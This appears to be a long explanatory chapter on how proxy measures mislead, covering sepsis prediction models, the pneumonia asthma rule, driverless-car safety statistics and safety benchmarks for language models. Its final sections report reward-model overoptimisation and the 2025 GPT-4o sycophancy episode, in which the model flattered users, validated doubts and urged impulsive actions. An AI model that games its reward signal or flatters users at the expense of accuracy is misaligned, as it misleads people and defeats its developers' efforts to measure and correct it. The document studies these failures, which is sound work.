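Epic released a second version in 2022, which it trained on a clinical definition of sepsis. Hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested locally tuned copies on 227,091 visits to four American health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and this time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were in line with outsiders' results. The new version performed better than the old one at every site.

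The second version also did much better on the test that the first had failed. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. Correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site, so the second version does give some warning before clinicians act. But more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

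Most alerts are still false. Of every 1,000 patients in the Michigan test, 41 developed sepsis. With the cut-off set to catch 60% of cases, the model flags about 25 of them, but it also flags 17% of the other 959 patients, or about 163 people. Only 13% of its alerts are therefore correct, compared with 20% to 26% at the other three sites. The Michigan test also left out 30% of sepsis cases there, because those patients met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on scores from that first hour without a blood count.

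Evaluators can also get different results for the same model by changing the definition of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, with its scores hidden so they couldn't influence clinicians. Of 198,494 visits, 5,832 involved sepsis under the definition common in research, 3,881 under one designed for public health surveillance, and 2,366 under one based on Medicare's rules for reporting hospital quality. The AUCs were 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively, and a vendor could truthfully advertise any of them.

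The choice of patients also affects the AUC. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and very few of them had sepsis. It is easy to tell a patient with sepsis from someone with a sprained ankle. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC under the research definition was only 0.75. It was also 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first lactate order, though leaving out scores after cultures or antibiotics made no difference.

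In a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version without local tuning on 31,951 stays at the Tufts hospitals near Boston. When they used each patient's highest score, as most evaluators do, the AUC was 0.86 and there were about six false alerts for every true one. When they instead went through each stay hour by hour and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC dropped to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

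Tuttle and colleagues think the usual method overstates the model's performance. For patients with sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores any earlier false alarm. Patients without sepsis typically stayed less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. The hourly method also has a weakness, because its results depend on the length of the window, but it is closer to a doctor's experience of receiving a series of alerts that each require a decision.

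The research definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, depends partly on what doctors did. It requires signs of organ damage around the time of a suspected infection, and researchers infer the suspicion from an order for a culture together with antibiotics. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that a patient whose sepsis nobody treated doesn't count as a case. Their results can show that the model gives an alert before doctors act, but not that it finds patients whom doctors would have missed. The depression tool's records had the same gap. Wong, Currey and colleagues also did not measure whether using the model saves lives.

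The timing of the label is a proxy too. A sepsis model's warning time is measured back from when the patient meets a formal definition of sepsis, which is not necessarily when the patient needs treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a study in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. By that standard, an alert two hours before the patient met the definition would come five hours too late. Clinicians reading a case description may suspect sepsis sooner than those on a busy ward, so the real delay is probably shorter.

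### Emotion recognition

People disagree about what counts as sepsis, but laboratories can measure failing kidneys and bacteria in the blood. Software said to detect emotions from faces has no comparable measurements to check against. Suppose a company pays people to label 100,000 photographs as happy, angry or sad, and trains a model that matches their labels almost perfectly. The model predicts what an onlooker would call the expression. To claim that it detects anger, the company would also need evidence that angry people usually make the faces labelled angry, and that people who make those faces are usually angry rather than, for example, frowning because the sun is in their eyes.

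Raji and colleagues list emotion detection as an impossible task, along with inferring criminality from a face. They quote Veale and Borgesius, who object that sellers use "oversimplified, questionable taxonomies" of emotion and wrongly assume that expressions mean the same thing in every culture and context. These objections rule out a general claim to read emotions from faces, but they don't prove that emotion detection is impossible. A face may carry some information about a feeling in a particular setting, and a developer could test a narrow claim by asking people how they felt, although their answers would be another proxy.

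Each claim in the table below would be much closer to the truth if the developer had described only what the model predicts. Some of the tools would then have been harder to publish or sell.

| System | What the records contain | What the model predicts | What the developer claimed | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-pain tool | Doctors' referrals | Where doctors would refer the patient | Suggests optimal treatments | Whether patients got better |
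| Depression tool | Diagnoses during cancer care | Who will get a diagnosis | Identifies patients at risk for depression | Cases that clinicians missed |
| Ear, nose and throat triage | Past triage decisions | How staff would have sorted the referral | Sorts referrals by the written criteria | Enough decisions that followed the criteria |
| Epic sepsis model, first version | Billing codes | Which stays the hospital will bill as sepsis | Helps identify sepsis that is hard to spot | Accuracy before doctors suspected sepsis, until 2024 |
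| Epic sepsis model, second version | Organ damage, cultures and antibiotics | Who will meet the Sepsis-3 definition | Detects sepsis early | Untreated cases, and whether fewer patients die |
| Emotion recognition (invented example) | Onlookers' labels for faces | What an onlooker would call the expression | Detects what a person feels | A dependable link between expression and feeling |

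## Can an accurate and consistent system be unsafe?

A model can accurately predict exactly what its developer says it predicts, and give the same answer every time, yet using it can still harm people. Accuracy measures how well a system's outputs match records, and consistency measures how well they match each other. Harm also depends on what people do with the outputs.

### Reliability and safety in engineering

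In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that a system can be reliable, which to engineers means that it meets its specification, and still be unsafe, because the specification may require something dangerous. She disputes the common belief that a system is safe if none of its parts fail.

One of her examples is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended, its legs unfolded and produced spurious signals, as was normal for the design. The software engineers had learned to treat such signals as a sign of landing, so the software shut off the engines too early and the craft crashed. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had not accounted for their interaction. Leveson (2019) describes a similar fault in a talk that covers battery fires on the Boeing 787. The aircraft's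 software met all its requirements, but it shut down the ventilation, leaving no way to direct smoke out of the cabin.

A system can also be safe without being reliable. Suppose a railway signal detects a fault in itself every week and turns red each time. Trains often wait unnecessarily, but the faults don't cause collisions. Leveson notes that people can be unreliable and safe too, as when operators prevent an accident by ignoring a procedure that doesn't suit the situation.

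In her account, safety is a property of the whole system, so engineers can't establish it by testing parts one at a time. Reliability can be a property of a single part or of the whole. A chemical plant that leaks poison while never missing a delivery is reliable but not safe. Kernahan and colleagues apply this idea to AI, writing that safety depends on the institutions around a model and so is not a "capability" of the model.

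Some researchers reply that organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control have few accidents because they work so reliably. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) answers that safety is the main goal of those organisations, at least in peacetime. When an organisation has a different main goal, its employees can do their jobs reliably and still compromise safety. Before the Columbia accident, for example, NASA gave its Space Shuttle staff screensavers that counted down to a launch deadline.

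A reliable system would be safe if its designers wrote every safety requirement into the specification. But to do that, they would have to foresee every hazard, which is very hard in a complex system.

### Equal accuracy, unequal harm

A single accuracy figure gives all errors equal weight. Suppose two tools each examine 10,000 patients, of whom 200 have an emergency, and each makes 100 errors. Tool A's errors are all needless checks, while Tool B's are all missed emergencies. Both tools are 99% accurate, and both may be perfectly consistent.

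To compare the harm, a hospital has to give each kind of error a weight. If a needless check counts as 1 and a missed emergency as w, then

harm = needless checks + w × missed emergencies

The table uses w = 200 and adds Tool C, which orders far more checks.

| Tool | Needless checks | Missed emergencies | Accuracy | Harm if w = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 99% | 100 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 99% | 20,000 |
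| C | 1,000 | 5 | 90% | 2,000 |

Tool C makes ten times as many errors as Tool B but does a tenth of the harm. People will disagree about how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to do a needless check, but they may not have to settle it, because Tool C does less harm than Tool B whenever missing an emergency is at least 11 times as bad.

The weight also determines when a tool should order a check. For a patient whose chance of an emergency is p, the expected harm of a check is 1 − p and the expected harm of no check is w × p. The tool should therefore order a check whenever p is above 1/(1 + w). With w = 200, it should check anyone with a risk above about 0.5%, even though most of those patients will turn out to be fine.

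### The asthma rule

Weighting errors helps only if the records show who was really in danger. In the mid-1990s, a US research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the project's methods, which produced readable rules, learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

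Doctors consider asthma a serious risk for someone with pneumonia, but pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than average. Hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and doctors credited that care for the low death rate. A conference abstract on the case, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, reports more cautiously that the doctors thought early intensive care was the probable cause. They added that people with asthma notice breathing trouble sooner and get to hospital faster.

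Suppose 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die at home and 5% in intensive care, and doctors send all of them to intensive care. Among other patients, 10% die. A model trained on the records gives asthma patients a 5% risk of death and everyone else 10%, and a test on held-back records would show that both figures are correct. If the hospital then sends home the patients the model rates as low-risk, 20% of those with asthma will die, which is 150 extra deaths per 1,000. The 5% figure was accurate only while doctors sent asthma patients to intensive care.

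No patient was harmed, because the project didn't use its most accurate models, which were neural networks. On one dataset, they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a visible weight. The team could have fixed the asthma problem in the networks, but nobody could read them to find other patterns of this kind. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The project chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but the team could correct that by changing one weight.

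Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died. They trained a newer kind of model that shows the effect of each input as a graph. It slightly outperformed logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843, and it learned the asthma pattern again. It also associated chronic lung disease and past chest pain with lower risk. The researchers suspected the same cause but wanted to investigate before editing the model. Doctors can find suspicious patterns in a readable model, but they still have to recognise which ones are wrong.

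### Accurate records of the wrong situation

Nobody had miscounted the deaths. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, uses the case to separate two things that developers often treat as one. The records showed who died under the care they actually received. The doctors wanted to know who would be at risk if all patients received the same quality of care. *Target specification bias* is Tal's name for a mismatch between the outcome that decision-makers have in mind and the outcome that the labels record. ("Bias" here has its statistical sense.)

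Write Y(home) for whether a patient would die if treated at home, and Y(hospital) for whether the same patient would die if admitted. Each patient's record contains only one of these, depending on where doctors treated that patient. A model trained on the records therefore learns

E[Y(care received) given x]

where x is what the hospital knows about the patient. To choose whom to admit, the hospital needs the number of deaths that admission would prevent:

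E[Y(home) − Y(hospital) given x]

In the invented figures above, the second quantity is 20% − 5% = 15 percentage points for asthma patients. Predicting the risk at home would be better than predicting recorded deaths, but it can still mislead. If 40% of patients with advanced cancer would die at home and 39% in hospital, ranking by risk at home puts them ahead of asthma patients, even though admission lowers their risk by only 1 percentage point. Tal allows for this by noting that doctors may want to compare predictions under several treatments.

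Better record-keeping can't remove the fault. Tal distinguishes it from clerical errors and faulty diagnostic tests, which more careful work can reduce. Developers also can't switch to a better label in the same data, as they could when spending was used as a proxy for illness, because no record shows how an admitted asthma patient would have fared at home. Guerdan and colleagues would call this an intervention effect.

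Tal compares the problem to that of measuring time. The official definition of the second refers to an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory can provide. Physicists therefore estimate how far each atomic clock departs from the ideal. For instance, they vary the density of the atoms and calculate how the clock would run at zero density. Tal wants developers of medical models to estimate and report the same kind of gap.

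But physicists can vary the density freely and have a well-tested theory of its effects, whereas a hospital can't withhold intensive care from asthma patients to see how many die. It could run a randomised trial for patients whose best treatment is uncertain, but for the others it has to make assumptions about why doctors treated some patients differently.

### Counting harms that rarely happen

Even when everyone agrees on which harm matters, it may be too rare to count. Suppose a company wants to show that its driverless cars kill fewer than 1.09 people per 100 million miles, which was about the average on American roads in the mid-2010s. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn). For 95% confidence, the company must drive so far that cars with a rate of r would have only a 5% chance of getting there without a death:

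e^(−rn) = 0.05

n = ln(20) / r ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. The calculation also assumes that the cars stay equally safe throughout the test, but software updates may change how safely they drive.

Companies therefore count events that happen more often. During testing, they can count *disengagements*, when a human test driver takes over or the software hands back control. Most of these would not have ended in a crash, and the count depends on the route and the driver's caution. A company could cut its rate by telling test drivers to wait longer before stepping in, which might make the tests more dangerous. Driver takeovers also can't be counted once cars run without a test driver.

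Injury crashes are much closer to the harm people care about. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, has published results for journeys without a human driver up to June 2026. Its mileage figures for five urban areas add up to 271 million. The company compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with an estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. It publishes the difference as a number and as a percentage, which together give the approximate number of crashes for each.

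| Kind of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 185 | 1,026 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment | 78 | 435 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

The last row is the most relevant and the least precise. With only three crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99% because of chance alone, even if the human estimate is exact. Even the low end would be a large improvement, but the row combines deaths with serious injuries. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over this distance, which is just short of the 275 million miles needed even with no deaths.

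Earlier studies show that results depend heavily on the measure chosen. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that, over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury but only 55% fewer crashes reported to police. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, a later study of 56.7 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections.

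*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types for all companies that report to the federal road safety agency. For example, if total crashes fall by 80% and intersection crashes fall by 96%, intersection crashes' share of the total falls to a fifth of what it was. This method doesn't need mileage data, but it can't show whether a company's cars crash less often than human drivers do.

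Insurance claims are another proxy for safety. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% relative to people driving recent cars with driver assistance. Liability claims depend on who is held responsible, while Waymo's crash counts include crashes regardless of fault. The two measures have different weaknesses, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers where they operate.

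It is weaker evidence about other places. Quartz (2026) cites analysts who caution that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Inferring fewer deaths from fewer injuries also assumes that the cars don't have some rare and deadly fault that human drivers lack. The very low number of serious crashes makes such a fault less likely, but ruling it out requires more miles of driving.

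### Safety tests for language models

Chatbot harms are harder to count than car crashes because they often happen out of the developer's sight. Developers therefore rely on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions or tasks with rules for scoring the answers. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether safety benchmarks measured anything other than general ability.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on ability tests such as mathematics and reading, and put the tests on the same scale. They then found the one weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores. Each model's value on this combination was its capability score. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. In the table, 1 means the more capable models always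 had better safety scores, and −1 means they always had worse ones.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not guessing from stereotypes | −0.37 |
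| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Ability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other, and ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated with general ability at least that strongly. Ren and colleagues warn of *safetywashing*, in which a company trains a bigger model, reports its higher score on such a benchmark and presents this as progress on safety.

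A safety benchmark can measure a real benefit even when its scores correlate highly with capability. If a more capable model stops repeating a medical myth, people who ask about it are safer, whatever caused the improvement. But the score is poor evidence that the developer did anything for safety beyond making the model more capable, and it may hide problems that get worse with capability. In this sample, the models that knew the most true answers also tended to agree most often with a user's wrong one. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either, since random scores would also have a low correlation with capability.

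These were models from 2024 or earlier, but later work supports much of the finding. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to ability tests than to other benchmarks for the same concept, although the relationship with ability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

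In one item from BBQ, a benchmark for bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and BBQ's accuracy score doesn't distinguish the two. Desai and colleagues found that this score correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies publish with a new model.

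Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked models differently, a problem Ren and colleagues had not examined. A developer could therefore pick whichever benchmark favoured its model. Two benchmarks were more alike if both had another language model grade the answers than if both tested the same concept. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the benchmarks are badly made, because a concept such as bias may cover several unrelated tendencies.

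Refusal benchmarks were an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and the benchmarks for these two behaviors measured clearly different things. A developer needs both results, because a chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score for refusing harmful ones.

Neither study assessed how harmful each failure would be. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. Most of the benchmarks therefore can't distinguish Tool A's errors from Tool B's.

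Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how often people make such requests. Suppose a chatbot refuses 98% of one kind of harmful request, which makes up 1% of all messages, and 90% of another kind, which makes up 0.01%. Per million messages, it gives 200 harmful answers of the first kind and 10 of the second, even though it refuses a larger share of the first kind. If the second kind concerns weapons that could kill thousands, those 10 answers may still matter more.

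Yu and colleagues tried a version of this calculation on teenagers' conversations about suicide attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the chosen standard for a good response in 12.5% of tests. After adding estimates of severity, response quality and how many teenagers use each product, they put the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol at about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5. They stress that this is an illustration, not a count of people harmed. Another language model graded the responses, and its grades matched an expert's on only 77% of the 30 responses that the researchers checked. Most of the gap comes from the assumption that OpenAI's product has 59% of these users and Anthropic's has 3%, so the gap is weak evidence of which chatbot is safer for any one teenager.

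## What happens when a language model is optimised against a proxy?

A developer optimises a language model by scoring its answers, adjusting the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely, and repeating the process. If the score is a proxy for quality, this favours good answers, but it also favours answers whose scores are too high. A hospital that ranks patients by predicted cost will also misjudge some of them, but unlike the model, the patients don't change to suit the measure.

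### What the training signals measure

Developers first train a language model on a huge collection of text to predict the next word (strictly the next *token*, which may be part of a word). The training signal is the average of

−log(probability the model gave to the word that came next)

and training makes this average as small as possible. Giving the actual next word a probability of 50% costs 0.69, and giving it 1% costs 4.6.

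This signal favours text that resembles what people write, whether or not it is true or useful. Developers therefore continue with ratings. People, or another language model, compare pairs of answers to the same request, and the developer trains a *reward model* to predict which answer the rater will prefer. If r is the reward model's score for an answer, the usual formula is

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

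so a lead of one point means that the rater prefers A about 73% of the time. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). For programming and mathematics, developers can also use automated checks, such as software tests or a program that verifies proofs.

| Training signal | What it measures | What people take it to measure |
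|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | How well the model predicts what people wrote | Knowledge |
| Ratings by people or models | Which answer a rater prefers at the time | Accuracy and helpfulness |
| Automated checks | Whether an output passes a particular test | Whether the output does the job |

Developers combine these signals, and the weight given to each shapes the finished model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the things the company considers when choosing reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

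Even automated checks, which seem the most objective, depend on somebody deciding what to check. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, point out that if a checker systematically rewards bad outputs, its developer has specified it wrongly. A reward model that does so may be an accurate record of what raters prefer. Higgins, Gillett and colleagues (2024), writing about psychological tests in *Proxy failure and poor measurement practices in psychological science*, argue that making a proxy easier to read can make it less faithful, because researchers drop the evidence that is harder to summarise. A row of passed software tests is likewise easy to read, but it gives no information about requirements for which nobody wrote a test.

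### Why picking the highest score makes the error worse

In a simple model, an answer's score is S = V + X, where V is its true value and X is the error. V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Because the error averages zero, someone who checked answers at random would find the scores right on average.

Now take an answer that scores 4. V and X have the same distribution, so on average they contribute equally to the score, and the answer's expected true value is 2. The other two points are error. For other variances, the general formula is

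E[V given S = s] = s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

The error grows as the developer selects from more answers. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of 10 answers, its score averages about 2.2, of which 1.1 is error. With 1,000 answers, the top score averages about 4.6, of which 2.3 is error. The answers keep improving, but only half as much as their scores do.

Higher-scoring answers may not keep improving if a few scores contain enormous errors. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a flourish that adds 10 points to its score and nothing to its value. An answer that scores 4 almost certainly lacks the flourish, so its expected true value is still 2. An answer that scores 10 almost certainly has it and would otherwise score 0, so its expected true value is 0, the same as that of an answer picked at random.

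With *heavy-tailed* errors, there is always a chance of a still bigger flourish. Formally, the error X is heavy-tailed if

e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every t > 0

which means that extreme errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove what happens if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As a developer raises the cut-off for accepting answers, the expected true value of the accepted answers eventually returns to the average for all answers. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

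Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in the scores from two open reward models. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, though one set of scores for random text was ambiguous. A search for inputs with extreme scores found only small gains. This suggests that the errors were light-tailed too, but they could not observe the errors directly. They also doubt that error and true value are independent in practice, and warn that future reward signals may have heavier tails.

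### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as optimisation against a proxy continues. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the truth instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on the large model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against these proxies, either by picking the best of n answers or by reinforcement learning.

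They used *KL divergence* to measure how far optimisation had moved the model. This is the average, over the optimised model's answers, of log(p_new / p_old), where p_old and p_new are an answer's probabilities before and after optimisation. Picking the best of n answers gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the true score R followed

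R = d × (α − β × d) for the best of n

R = d × (α − β × log d) for reinforcement learning

where they estimated α and β from the results. The true score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For the best of n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the true score peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance it is back where it started, and with more optimisation the answers become worse than the original model's. With reinforcement learning, the peak is where log d = α/β − 1. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

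Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because a higher score would then always mean a higher expected true value. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping.

These experiments used GPT-3 models, but later work has found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It measures quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a curve quadratic in KL divergence.

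Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of rating data. In their simplified theory, answers have independent, normally distributed true values with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all possible answers suits any given prompt. If raters compare M pairs and the developer limits the KL divergence to K, the average gain in true value is at most

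σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Moving further from the original model can still help while K is the smaller quantity in the brackets. Once K is the larger one, only more data can raise the limit, and it does so slowly. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million raises the limit by only about 38%.

They tested the shape of this formula on up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. However, both this study and Gao's leave out a further source of error, since human raters may prefer answers that only appear to be what they want.

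### Remedies for overoptimisation

A common remedy is a *KL penalty*, which subtracts points as the language model moves away from the original. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early: it limited the damage but did not improve the true score at any given distance from the original. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

A KL penalty also gives no guarantee if errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose a model gives a certain worthless answer once in a million times, and the reward model overrates that answer by 10,000 points. If training raises the frequency to once in 1,000, the average reward rises by about 10 points, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006, so the penalty hardly increases. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward would rule out this catastrophic case, though a worthless answer could still score the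 maximum.

Better reward models helped more in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Larger reward models and more training comparisons both led to higher true scores, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Correcting for answer length was less successful in the study of direct training methods, where it changed the trade-off between quality and KL divergence but didn't prevent overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

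Developers can also collect fresh ratings as the model changes, so the reward model's training data includes the new kinds of answer. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add β × d × log k to the true score. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which combining several reward models, or adjusting scores pessimistically, also reduced the problem.

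### Approval in place of accuracy

*Sycophancy* in a language model is a tendency to agree with or flatter users even when they are wrong. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The company says the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which made this a safety problem as well as an annoyance. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

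The update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI didn't say exactly what the primary signal measures, but the changes gave more weight to pleasing the user and less to accuracy.

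OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Suppose a correction scores one point more than a flattering answer for accuracy but half a point less for approval, and the developer multiplies the approval score by a weight w. Training favours the correction as long as w is below 2. If w starts at 1.2 and two changes each add 0.5, either change alone raises w only to 1.7, but both together raise it to 2.2, and training then favours the flattering answer.

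OpenAI's automated tests looked good before the release, but none specifically measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but the trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings as the training, so this was weak reassurance. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway. Afterwards it said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behavioural problems block a release. It did not publish figures showing how much these changes helped.

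Shapira and colleagues explain how training can magnify a small preference for agreement. In an idealised version of RLHF, each answer's new probability is proportional to

old probability × e^(β × r)

where r is its reward and β is now the strength of optimisation. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim in 20% of its answers, and every agreeing answer gets one more point than every correction. The odds of agreeing then grow by a factor of e^β. If corrections instead get one more point, the odds shrink by the same factor.

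| Strength β | Agrees, if agreement earns 1 point more | Agrees, if correction earns 1 point more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 8% |
| 2 | 65% | 3% |
| 3 | 83% | 1% |

RLHF can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on what raters prefer. Because real rewards vary from answer to answer, the direction can even change during training. Corrections may score higher on average, but if a few agreeing answers score extremely high, strong optimisation will favour those answers. Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that reward gaps were common and predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall.

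Their remedy is to subtract points for agreement, using the smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from rising above its original level. In the example, a one-point penalty returns the model to agreeing 20% of the time. The proof covers idealised training. A developer also needs a dependable way to recognise agreement, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, warns that a scorer may confuse politeness with endorsing a false claim.

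### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Language models also *hallucinate*, meaning they produce plausible falsehoods. In May 2025, Adam Kalai and fellow researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such errors first to next-word prediction and then to the way developers grade models.

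A model trained to predict the next word can produce falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text is true. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that is missing from its data. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model with only this training will hallucinate on such facts at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of them that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. This is because the number of facts that appear once indicates roughly how many others are missing altogether.

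These errors are not inevitable in a finished product. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Training on ratings has also reduced some falsehoods, including common misconceptions. But nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing a hallucination.

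Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing always pays unless p is zero. Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point. If a wrong answer instead costs k points, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × k

This is above zero only if

p > k / (1 + k)

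The break-even confidence is 50% for a penalty of one point, 75% for three points and 90% for nine. To set a chosen threshold t, an examiner makes the penalty t/(1 − t). (Kalai and colleagues' text pairs 75% with a penalty of two points, but that gives a threshold of about 67%.)

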